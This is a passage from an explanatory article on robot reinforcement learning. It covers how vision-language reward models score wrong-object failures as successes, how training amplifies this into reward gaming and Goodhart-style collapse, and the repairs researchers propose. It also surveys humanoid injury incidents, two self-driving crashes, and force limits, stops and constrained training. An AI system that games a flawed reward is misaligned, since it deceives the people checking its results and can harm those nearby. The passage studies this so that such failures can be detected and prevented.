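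Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a physical Franka arm at a real cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each condition had 120 trials, spread across three trained policies for Robometer and three for true completion. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2 per cent, and the policies trained on true completion in 10.0 per cent. The success rate rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and to 20.0 per cent with true completion.

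The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the effect appears on hardware but its size is uncertain. The experiment shows that a fault learned in simulation can carry over to a real arm, but it does not test training on the arm itself with Robometer as the reward.

### Why both checks passed

Robometer had a discrimination score of .850 on the starting policy's attempts. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give .5. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, the discrimination score was just .539.

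The overall score hid this because wrong-object failures were fairly rare. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer. The other 352 were easy to tell from successes, with a discrimination score of .914. The weighted average is

$$\frac{72 \times .539 + 352 \times .914}{424} = .850.$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall figure would still have been .759.

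Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. When the researchers rescored the same videos with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average than attempts that opened the top one (.75 against .60). With "pick up the cup", all the average scores fell below .02. Some robot policies also ignore part of an instruction, as described earlier, so a policy and its judge can share this weakness.

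The success rate improved because Robometer gave successes high scores too. Training of this kind usually maximises the score while limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. For the best possible compromise between the two, the probability of each attempt changes according to

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}} \times e^{\text{score}/\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy change more to raise the score. Suppose, for simplicity, that every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The scores here are invented, but the starting rates are close to those in the drawer task.

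| Outcome | Old probability | Score | Old probability × $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.8 | 0.842 | 33% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.8 | 0.693 | 27% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 1.029 | 40% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 2.565. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both nearly double, while the share of other failures falls. If the wrong object had scored 0.2, success would have risen to about 40 per cent and wrong-object failures fallen to 10 per cent.

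When $\beta$ is large, the policy changes only a little, and an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes. In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 overall.

If the wrong object scores slightly higher, success can rise at first and then collapse, as in Goodhart's law. If its score in the example is raised to 0.9, success climbs to 31 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$ but falls below 1 per cent at $\beta = 0.02$, because nearly every attempt then goes for the wrong object. Luo and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when they limited training to choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the policy's movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object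 failures rose from 8 to 54.

Wrong-object failures clearly rose in 11 of the 29 settings in the full set of these restricted experiments, which covered two tasks and two reward models.

### Predicting and repairing the fault

The formula uses only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when the robot stacked the decoy, it did so in place of the right cube. Stacking the decoy therefore had to be compared with stacking the right cube rather than with all attempts.

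When the decoy was nearly the same red as the correct cube, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube was in the second position. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks if the decoy was in that position, but not if the cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase if training mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one, because the scores then favoured the first position overall. All three predictions were correct. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the first arrangement and fell from 18 per cent to zero in the other two.

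The mixed case shows that applying the formula takes some judgement. If applied separately to each decoy colour, it would have wrongly predicted that the right cube's share of stacks would fall with the near-red decoy. The researchers got the right answer by taking into account that the policy made a single choice of position for both colours.

They recommend scoring and labelling the starting policy's attempts before any training, which took between 120 and 512 attempts in their studies. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, engineers should expect training to produce more of them. This check was right in all nine of their main studies, although they made two of the nine predictions after training. It can only detect the risk of failures that somebody has thought to label.

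The repair changes the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, then renders the images again for scoring. A robot that wrongly pulled the upper drawer no longer gets credit, because the drawer appears not to have moved. With this reward, wrong-object stacks fell to zero and success in the stacking task rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials and succeeded in 18.3 per cent. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help.

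A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object moved more than a millimetre. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Penalties on a robot's overall impact can have the same problem.

The re-rendering repair needs a simulator that can move objects back. It could also hide side effects, though the drawer task hardly tests this. If a robot knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the program would stand the vase up again before scoring the attempt.

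### Language models that write the reward

A language model can also write a reward function as code. Eureka, introduced in 2023, is the best-known early example. It had a language model write several candidate rewards, trained simulated robots on them, and gave the model the results so that it could improve them. Text2Reward, from the same period, also turned task descriptions into reward code. In some later work, the language model helps select which parts of the robot's surroundings the reward should take into account.

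Liang and colleagues point out that most of these methods need information that a real robot often lacks. For example, code that rewards a shorter distance between a sock and a drawer needs the positions of both. A simulator can supply these exactly, but a robot in a bedroom has to estimate them from its cameras. This is one reason to score images directly.

An advantage of code is that people can read it before training starts, but participants in Muslimani and colleagues' study often misjudged which of two reward formulas was better.

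A language model might add a term for fragile objects without being asked, which would improve on a formula that omits them, but it would still have to choose a weight for that term. Testing many candidate rewards doesn't settle the choice, because ranking them requires some measure of success. Eureka used a measure that people supplied, which is another proxy.

### Does knowledge of harm reach the robot's movements?

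A reward model could in principle judge safety as well as success. *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models need data on bad behaviour, includes a prompt for a model to score a robot from 0 to 100, with zero allowed for clear safety violations. The prompt can also describe particular failures to look for. These descriptions may help with the failures they cover, but someone has to anticipate those failures.

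Benchmarks such as Google DeepMind's ASIMOV test whether models recognise that an action would be undesirable or unsafe for a robot to take. A correct answer is useful if another part of the robot acts on it, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise danger while the arm is moving, or that the robot will change its movement in response.

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether three vision-language models could tell whether a robot was touching something and whether it was about to. The best score on either question was 56 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed collisions and false alarms. Contact with furniture and other parts of the scene was consistently harder to detect than the risk of contact with a person. Giving the models depth images did not reliably solve the problem.

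*HazardArena* (2026) tested a physical robot arm controlled by $\pi_0$, a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. Researchers trained the policy further on safe tasks only, then gave it safe and hazardous instructions in five groups, including one about a baby and one about fire. In the baby group, both kinds of instruction asked the robot to hand something over, so they required much the same movement. Across all five groups, the robot completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the hazardous ones, so whatever the pretrained model had learned about babies and fire did little to stop the arm.

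After further training that included refusals, the robot completed only 0.4 per cent of the hazardous tasks, while its success on safe tasks stayed about the same at 47.4 per cent. This is strong evidence that training can connect a hazardous instruction to a refusal. Five groups of tasks are too few to show whether the robot would refuse a hazard unlike those in its training. A low completion rate can also reflect clumsiness rather than caution. In the mixing tasks, the robot sometimes began the dangerous procedure but dropped something before finishing.

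These tests used hazardous instructions, whereas "tidy the room" is harmless and the danger comes from how the tidying robot does it. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) comes closer to that case. It showed three robot policies about 1,500 videos in which a hazard develops into visible harm, always with the instruction "complete the household task", and measured whether the policies' internal activity became unusual as the harm approached.

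The policies' internal activity did change near the moment of harm, most clearly in the parts that process images and language. But accidents also involve sudden movement. When the researchers compared moments with similar motion and visual change, the difference shrank to about a third of its original size, so some of the apparent sensitivity to danger was probably a response to fast movement. In one of the three policies, GR00T N1.7, activity in the language part remained clearly unusual after this correction. This is promising, but unusual internal activity may not lead to safer movement.

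A simulated robot that follows directions in everyday language can be scored as successful even when it moves unsafely. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) examined six published systems and found that between 38.5 and 56.8 per cent of their successful journeys included a collision. The simulator normally lets a robot slide along an obstacle after hitting it, so collisions have little effect on its score. When obstacles blocked the robot instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

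The researchers also found that the robot's distance to nearby surfaces and its recent movements predicted collisions better than signals from the policy itself. Adding a guard to five of the systems reduced the number of steps with collisions by 62 to 98 per cent and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points when obstacles blocked the robot. Measuring distance may therefore be a better safeguard against collisions than relying on what the policy has learned. A distance sensor cannot detect that a cupboard is the wrong place for medicine, so it would not help with harms that depend on what things mean to people.

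### Does broader knowledge close the gap?

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested whether larger models' greater general knowledge makes them more reliable judges. They reworded the instructions for 2,390 recordings of real robots without changing the meaning, so a reliable judge would give each video the same score every time. One model gave a video opposite scores for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

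Scores were least stable when rewordings replaced an action with the desired end state, or the reverse. With these rewordings, GPT-5.1 gave both failing and passing scores to the same video in 30 per cent of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 61 per cent. Larger models were not reliably more stable. The rate was 21 per cent for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models and 32 per cent for the larger. The small RoboReward model, trained specifically to score robots, had a much lower rate of 9 per cent, although it had some advantage because Jeung and colleagues built their test from the RoboReward benchmark.

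A model can give consistent scores and still be wrong. RoboReward 8B was also among the most consistent models in this test, yet it increased wrong-object failures in the drawer experiment. If a model gives a high score for opening any drawer, rewording the instruction won't expose the mistake.

Dharna and colleagues argue that models pretrained on internet data have not solved the problem of gamed objectives and can "supercharge" it. The robot experiments support the first claim better than the second. Robot arms have learned tasks from pretrained judges without anyone writing a detailed reward, and with the right training, such a judge can come fairly close to a human judge. The remaining errors tend to involve behaviour that resembles success, such as skilfully opening the wrong drawer. People are least likely to catch these failures when they look only at the score, or even at the success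 rate.

Luo and colleagues recommend monitoring training with measurements that don't depend on the reward model. This was easy in their drawer task because the simulator tracked how far each drawer had opened. A simple formula based on that distance was also a better reward than either pretrained model. Nobody has such a formula for a tidy living room. This makes a pretrained model attractive there, but it also means someone would have to watch the robot to check the model's judgements.

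## Have learned behaviours injured people, and what limits the harm?

Humanoid robots have injured several people since 2025, and at least some of these robots learned to move by reinforcement learning. No public account shows that a flawed reward or a wrongly learned goal caused an injury, though this is a plausible explanation in one case. Investigators have examined two car crashes much more closely, and rules hand-written by engineers played a large part in both.

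### What a body adds to a wrong objective

A robot that maximises the wrong score can hit somebody. The G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, is fairly small, at about 132 centimetres tall and 35 kilograms, and has a maximum joint torque of 120 newton-metres, according to Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot*. If a joint with that torque drives a lower leg 0.3 metres long, the foot can push with 120/0.3 = 400 newtons, roughly the weight of a 40-kilogram child. A leg that is already moving fast can strike harder. Unitree's newer H2-X can kick in a car door and lift the front of a vehicle, according to a company video described in Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

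Rare errors matter much more when a robot works near people than in simulation, because engineers cannot undo an injury to someone's eye the way they can reset a simulation. If a robot makes 2,000 arm movements a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, it makes a dangerous movement every five days on average.

The reward may also leave out the people at risk, just as it can leave out the vase in the path of a robot carrying a box. If a robot learns to stand up in a simulator that contains only the robot and a floor, a kick that would hit someone in the face earns the same reward as one that would hit nothing.

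Trial and error, which researchers call exploration, is another source of danger on a real robot. If a robot chooses 20 actions per second and picks 1 per cent of them at random, it takes 720 random actions an hour. Most will at worst make it wobble. But the robot has to hit a person, real or simulated, to learn from experience that doing so loses points.

### The robot that fell and kicked

The incident that looks most like the result of a wrong objective happened at a public performance in China. In a video that Futurism describes, a G1 loses its balance and a man who appears to be its operator tries to catch it. The robot hits the ground, thrashes its limbs and strikes him in the nose. He later squats with a nosebleed.

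Eren Chen, who says he works for the rival manufacturer Booster Robotics, shared the footage on 18 February 2026 and wrote that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". If he is right, the robot injured the man's nose as a side effect of doing what its training rewarded.

Some of the background supports him. Dezeen's product description says the G1 is based on deep reinforcement learning and simulation training, and Futurism notes that G1 robots in other videos often thrash when they fall. Researchers have also trained humanoid robots to get up after a fall. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* explains that such controllers are hard to design by hand because a robot can land in so many different positions.

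But none of this shows what Unitree rewarded. Chen may have a commercial interest in criticising the company, and he gave no evidence of inside knowledge. Futurism's article contains no reply from Unitree, and no public document confirms Chen's account. The thrashing could also have come from a walking or dancing policy that was still trying to balance a robot already on its side, in which case the fault would be a lack of skill rather than a wrong objective.

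The phrase "whatever it takes" may also make the reward sound more reckless than it would have to be to cause the accident. Designers commonly penalise wasted energy and jerky movement. A reward with both penalties would probably produce gentler kicks, but it still would not account for a man leaning over the robot. In work by He and colleagues, a simulated robot first discovered some way of getting up, then was trained to do so slowly and smoothly. This was done to make the movement work on a physical G1, but slow limbs are also less dangerous to someone nearby.

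### Kicks that somebody ordered

The most serious injury in these reports appears to have resulted from operator error. In November 2025, a humanoid robot performing at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊, 2026) reported in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* that the museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The company running the show confirmed that Unitree had made the robot.

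The museum's statement is better evidence of the cause than a stranger's interpretation of a video, because the museum could ask the people who were there, but the museum is also an interested party. A museum representative said the operator was still in training, and the family asked for proof of qualifications and training records but received none. There was also no solid barrier or warning line, so the operator's mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

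On 1 June 2026 a robot kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* says the robot was probably a G1 and that there were no clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (Sing Tao Headline 星岛头条, 2026) describes the robot punching and kicking as it advanced along a mat, then turning and kicking the boy before he could get away.

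The parents complained that staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. Someone at the park hung up when a newspaper called, and the exact cause was not established, according to the AI Incident Database. Even if the parents are right, the robot may have used a learned policy, because an operator can start a kick with a button while a policy controls the joints to keep the robot balanced. But the kick would then have been part of the show, and the mistake was to perform it within reach of a child. A fence would have prevented that, but a better reward function might not have.

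A robot can hurt someone by copying them accurately. In December 2025 a Unitree G1 humanoid was copying the movements of a man practising martial arts. When he kicked, the robot kicked too and hit him in the groin. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) treats this as an example of the risk of malfunction, but the robot's task was to copy him accurately, and nothing in the summary suggests that it did so badly. Its objective apparently didn't account for where he was standing.

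### Malfunctions, near misses and allegations

Other robots have moved in ways that nobody seems to have ordered. China Newsweek reports that in Chengdu in February 2026, a robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue injuries. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) calls this a malfunction but does not identify the faulty part. A navigation error, a slipping foot or a lost radio signal could have sent the robot towards the crowd.

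The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) gives a more specific explanation for an incident in which a Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, began moving violently during testing and knocked over the computer that controlled it. The summary attributes this to badly tuned algorithms for restoring the robot's balance. But an AI system wrote the summary, which the OECD does not present as its official view, and the word "attacked" suggests an intention for which there is no evidence.

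Videos are weak evidence too. In September 2026 a Unitree robot in a laboratory in Shaoxing suddenly began spinning kicks that narrowly missed an engineer's face. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* says the robot knocked a mobile phone out of his reach, while a social media post embedded in the same article says it kicked a remote control from his hand. The difference matters because an engineer holding a remote control may have just given the robot a command. New Yellow River (新黄河, 2026) reported in *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* that another popular clip, supposedly of a G1 attacking people in China, showed a performance staged by an Indonesian marketing team.

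Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, sued the company in November 2025, claiming that it dismissed him for raising safety concerns. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, his complaint describes an impact test in which a Figure 02 robot produced twenty times the force that causes pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

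Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are false. The published accounts of his allegations describe near misses rather than an injury. If the measurements are correct, they show how much harm the robot could do, but give little indication of how likely it is to hit someone. The accounts also don't explain whether the punch came from a learned policy, a faulty sensor or something else. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, reports a further allegation that Figure removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. If true, that was a safety decision that no change to the robot's training could correct.

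None of the public accounts of these humanoid incidents includes the reward function, a description of the training environment, or a log showing which controller was active. Without this information, nobody outside the companies can tell what kind of failures these were.

The incidents do not provide an injury rate either. China Newsweek cites a market estimate that robot rentals in China were worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026. With that much growth, injuries could become more common even if each performance became safer.

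### Two crashes that officials investigated

Harm from self-driving cars is much better documented publicly. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software first labelled her a vehicle, then changed the label several times. The software identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.

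Self-driving cars typically use trained neural networks to label objects, so this part of the failure was probably learned. But the official report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes rules that made the mistake worse. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept discarding the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road. After recognising the emergency, it held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. At about 40 miles per hour, a car travels 18 metres in that time.

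According to investigators quoted in Fortune (2019), the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This omission closely resembles a missing condition in a reward function, but here people left the condition out of ordinary software, so a correctly specified reward would not have fixed the problem. Uber told the investigators that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

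The car also had a human safety driver, who was looking down towards her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety practices as a contributing factor. People assigned to catch rare mistakes are a weak safeguard if nothing keeps them attentive.

In a 2023 crash, a driverless Cruise car further injured a pedestrian during a manoeuvre intended to make the car safe. On 2 October in San Francisco, a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise then recalled 950 cars, telling the federal road-safety regulator in its recall notice that the collision software could make a car pull over when it should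 stay where it was.

Getting out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but dangerous when somebody is under the car. The car seems to have misjudged what it had hit and then carried out a pull-over response that engineers had designed. It is unclear from the public documents how much of that judgement was learned. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a report that left out the dragging. Early accounts of an accident can therefore omit the fact that explains it, even when the law requires a company to report.

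### Limits on force and speed

Engineers can limit the harm without knowing why a policy might go wrong. A separate safety controller can cap the motors' speed and torque regardless of the policy's output. The policy may still produce a bad movement, but a person hit by the robot is less likely to be seriously injured.

A 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/TS 15066, shows how to calculate such a cap for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a mass on a spring. If $F$ is the highest permitted force, $k$ the stiffness of that body part, and $m_H$ and $m_R$ the effective masses of the body part and the robot, the highest permitted speed is

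$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\mu}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}.$$

For a brief impact on an adult's chest, the specification permits a force of 280 newtons and models the chest with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. If a 35-kilogram G1 is treated as one solid lump, the reduced mass $\mu$ is 18.7 kilograms and the highest permitted speed is 0.41 metres per second. Dezeen quotes Unitree as saying the G1 can trot at more than 2 metres per second. In this model, a collision at 2 metres per second would produce almost 1,400 newtons, about five times the limit. The calculation probably overstates the force, because the robot's joints would give way a little in a real collision.

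Padding helps by softening the contact. Reducing the combined stiffness to a quarter doubles the permitted speed. But the values are based on research with adults and do not establish what is safe for a five-year-old. The specification also gives no permitted force for a brief blow to the face, and instead calls for preventing such contact wherever reasonably practicable.

A speed cap also makes a robot less useful. An arm that sorts socks can move slowly, but a humanoid that trips has to move a foot quickly to avoid falling. If the cap is too low, it will fall more often, possibly onto someone. Designers can reduce this conflict by making the robot lighter or capping its arms more tightly than its legs.

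### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Another approach is to stop the robot before it reaches anyone. A protective stop starts automatically, for example when a sensor detects a person too close, while an emergency stop usually depends on someone pressing a button. The required distance has to cover how far the person and the robot both move before the robot is still. In simplified form,

$$S = v_H(t_r+t_s) + v_R t_r + b,$$

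where $v_H$ and $v_R$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the time the system needs to react, $t_s$ is the time the robot needs to stop, and $b$ is how far it travels while stopping. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. If it reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop, the distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres. Designers also add a margin for sensor errors and for an arm that might reach past the sensor.

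A park manager using the pseudonym Huang Nan complained to China Newsweek that nobody in the business knows what the safe distance should be. His park trains its operators, posts a separate safety attendant and clears the crowd before large movements, but he says such precautions are entirely voluntary. The formula could provide a starting point if the robot can stop. A humanoid midway through a spinning kick has one foot on the ground and may fall if it freezes.

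Cutting the power can be worse. A typical factory arm is bolted to the floor and has brakes that hold its joints when the power goes off. A standing humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so it collapses without them. If it topples like a stiff uniform rod of length $L$, its top hits the floor at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{3gL},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.32 metres this is 6.2 metres per second, about three times the G1's quoted trotting speed. A real robot would crumple instead of falling like a rod, but anyone who stood within its height of it could still be hurt.

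Machine-safety standards distinguish three ways to stop a machine: cutting power at once, bringing it to a controlled halt before cutting power, and halting it with the power still on. A humanoid can use the second method by sitting or kneeling first, so that it has much less far to fall when the power is cut. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility Robotics' Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026. The robot monitors its surroundings for people and can move away, stand still or sit down.

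Sitting down takes time and requires working legs, and the robot must detect the person first. The company says that Digit 5 uses "proprietary AI algorithms" as well as sensors to detect people. If that detection is learned, the protection partly depends on learning and can fail for people or postures that were rare in training. The robot also can't make a controlled stop if its balance system is malfunctioning. In the H1 incident, people regained control only by shutting off the power completely. A humanoid therefore needs both a controlled stop and a power cutoff, and someone has to decide in advance when a fall is less dangerous than letting the robot keep moving.

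Safety standards still only partly cover such machines. ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025, and has a separate standard, ISO 13482, for personal care robots. It has also been developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the use of key safety standards in research lagged behind the technology. China Newsweek reports that public robot shows in China have no common standard for barriers, viewing distances or operator training, and cites experts who want safety assessments and accident reports for robots in public places.

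### Putting a limit into the training

Designers can also try to teach the policy to avoid harm. In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot receives a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for unwanted events. The algorithm looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

$J_R$ is again the expected total reward, $J_C$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit on that cost, for example one contact with a person in every ten deliveries. Many algorithms adjust the weight on contacts, $\lambda$, automatically. They subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, raise $\lambda$ while the robot exceeds the limit, and lower $\lambda$ when the robot is well within the limit.

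Suppose a delivery robot can use two policies, and each contact with a person has a cost of 1.

| Policy | Reward per trip | Expected contacts per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.3 |
| Slow | 6 | 0 |

If $d$ is 0.1, always driving fast breaks the limit, while always driving slowly satisfies it and earns 6 points. The highest-scoring solution within the limit is to drive fast on one trip in three, which averages 7.33 points and exactly 0.1 contacts per trip. The robot then obeys the constraint on average but is still reckless on a third of its trips, and the average does not protect the people it meets on those trips.

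Setting $d$ to zero removes the fast trips in this example. In a real building, where a child may run into even a careful robot, a zero limit might keep the robot parked, as Asimov's first law would. The basic method also applies the limit only to the policy it is searching for. During training, the algorithm estimates a movement's cost by trying it, so it may exceed the limit many times before it learns to stay within it. This is another reason to train in simulation and to keep the caps and stops on the physical robot.

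Most importantly, the cost is also a formula that somebody has to write. If it counts contacts, brushing a sleeve counts the same as breaking a nose. If it adds up force, many harmless touches can count as much as one serious blow. If it relies on front bumpers, the robot may reverse into people, as the Roomba reportedly did with furniture.

Training for a G1 that has fallen over might sensibly penalise the force of its limbs against people nearby. The simulator would then have to include people who stand and move as they do around a falling robot. The man with the bloody nose was trying to catch the robot, so a designer who imagined only spectators at a safe distance would have left out someone in his position.
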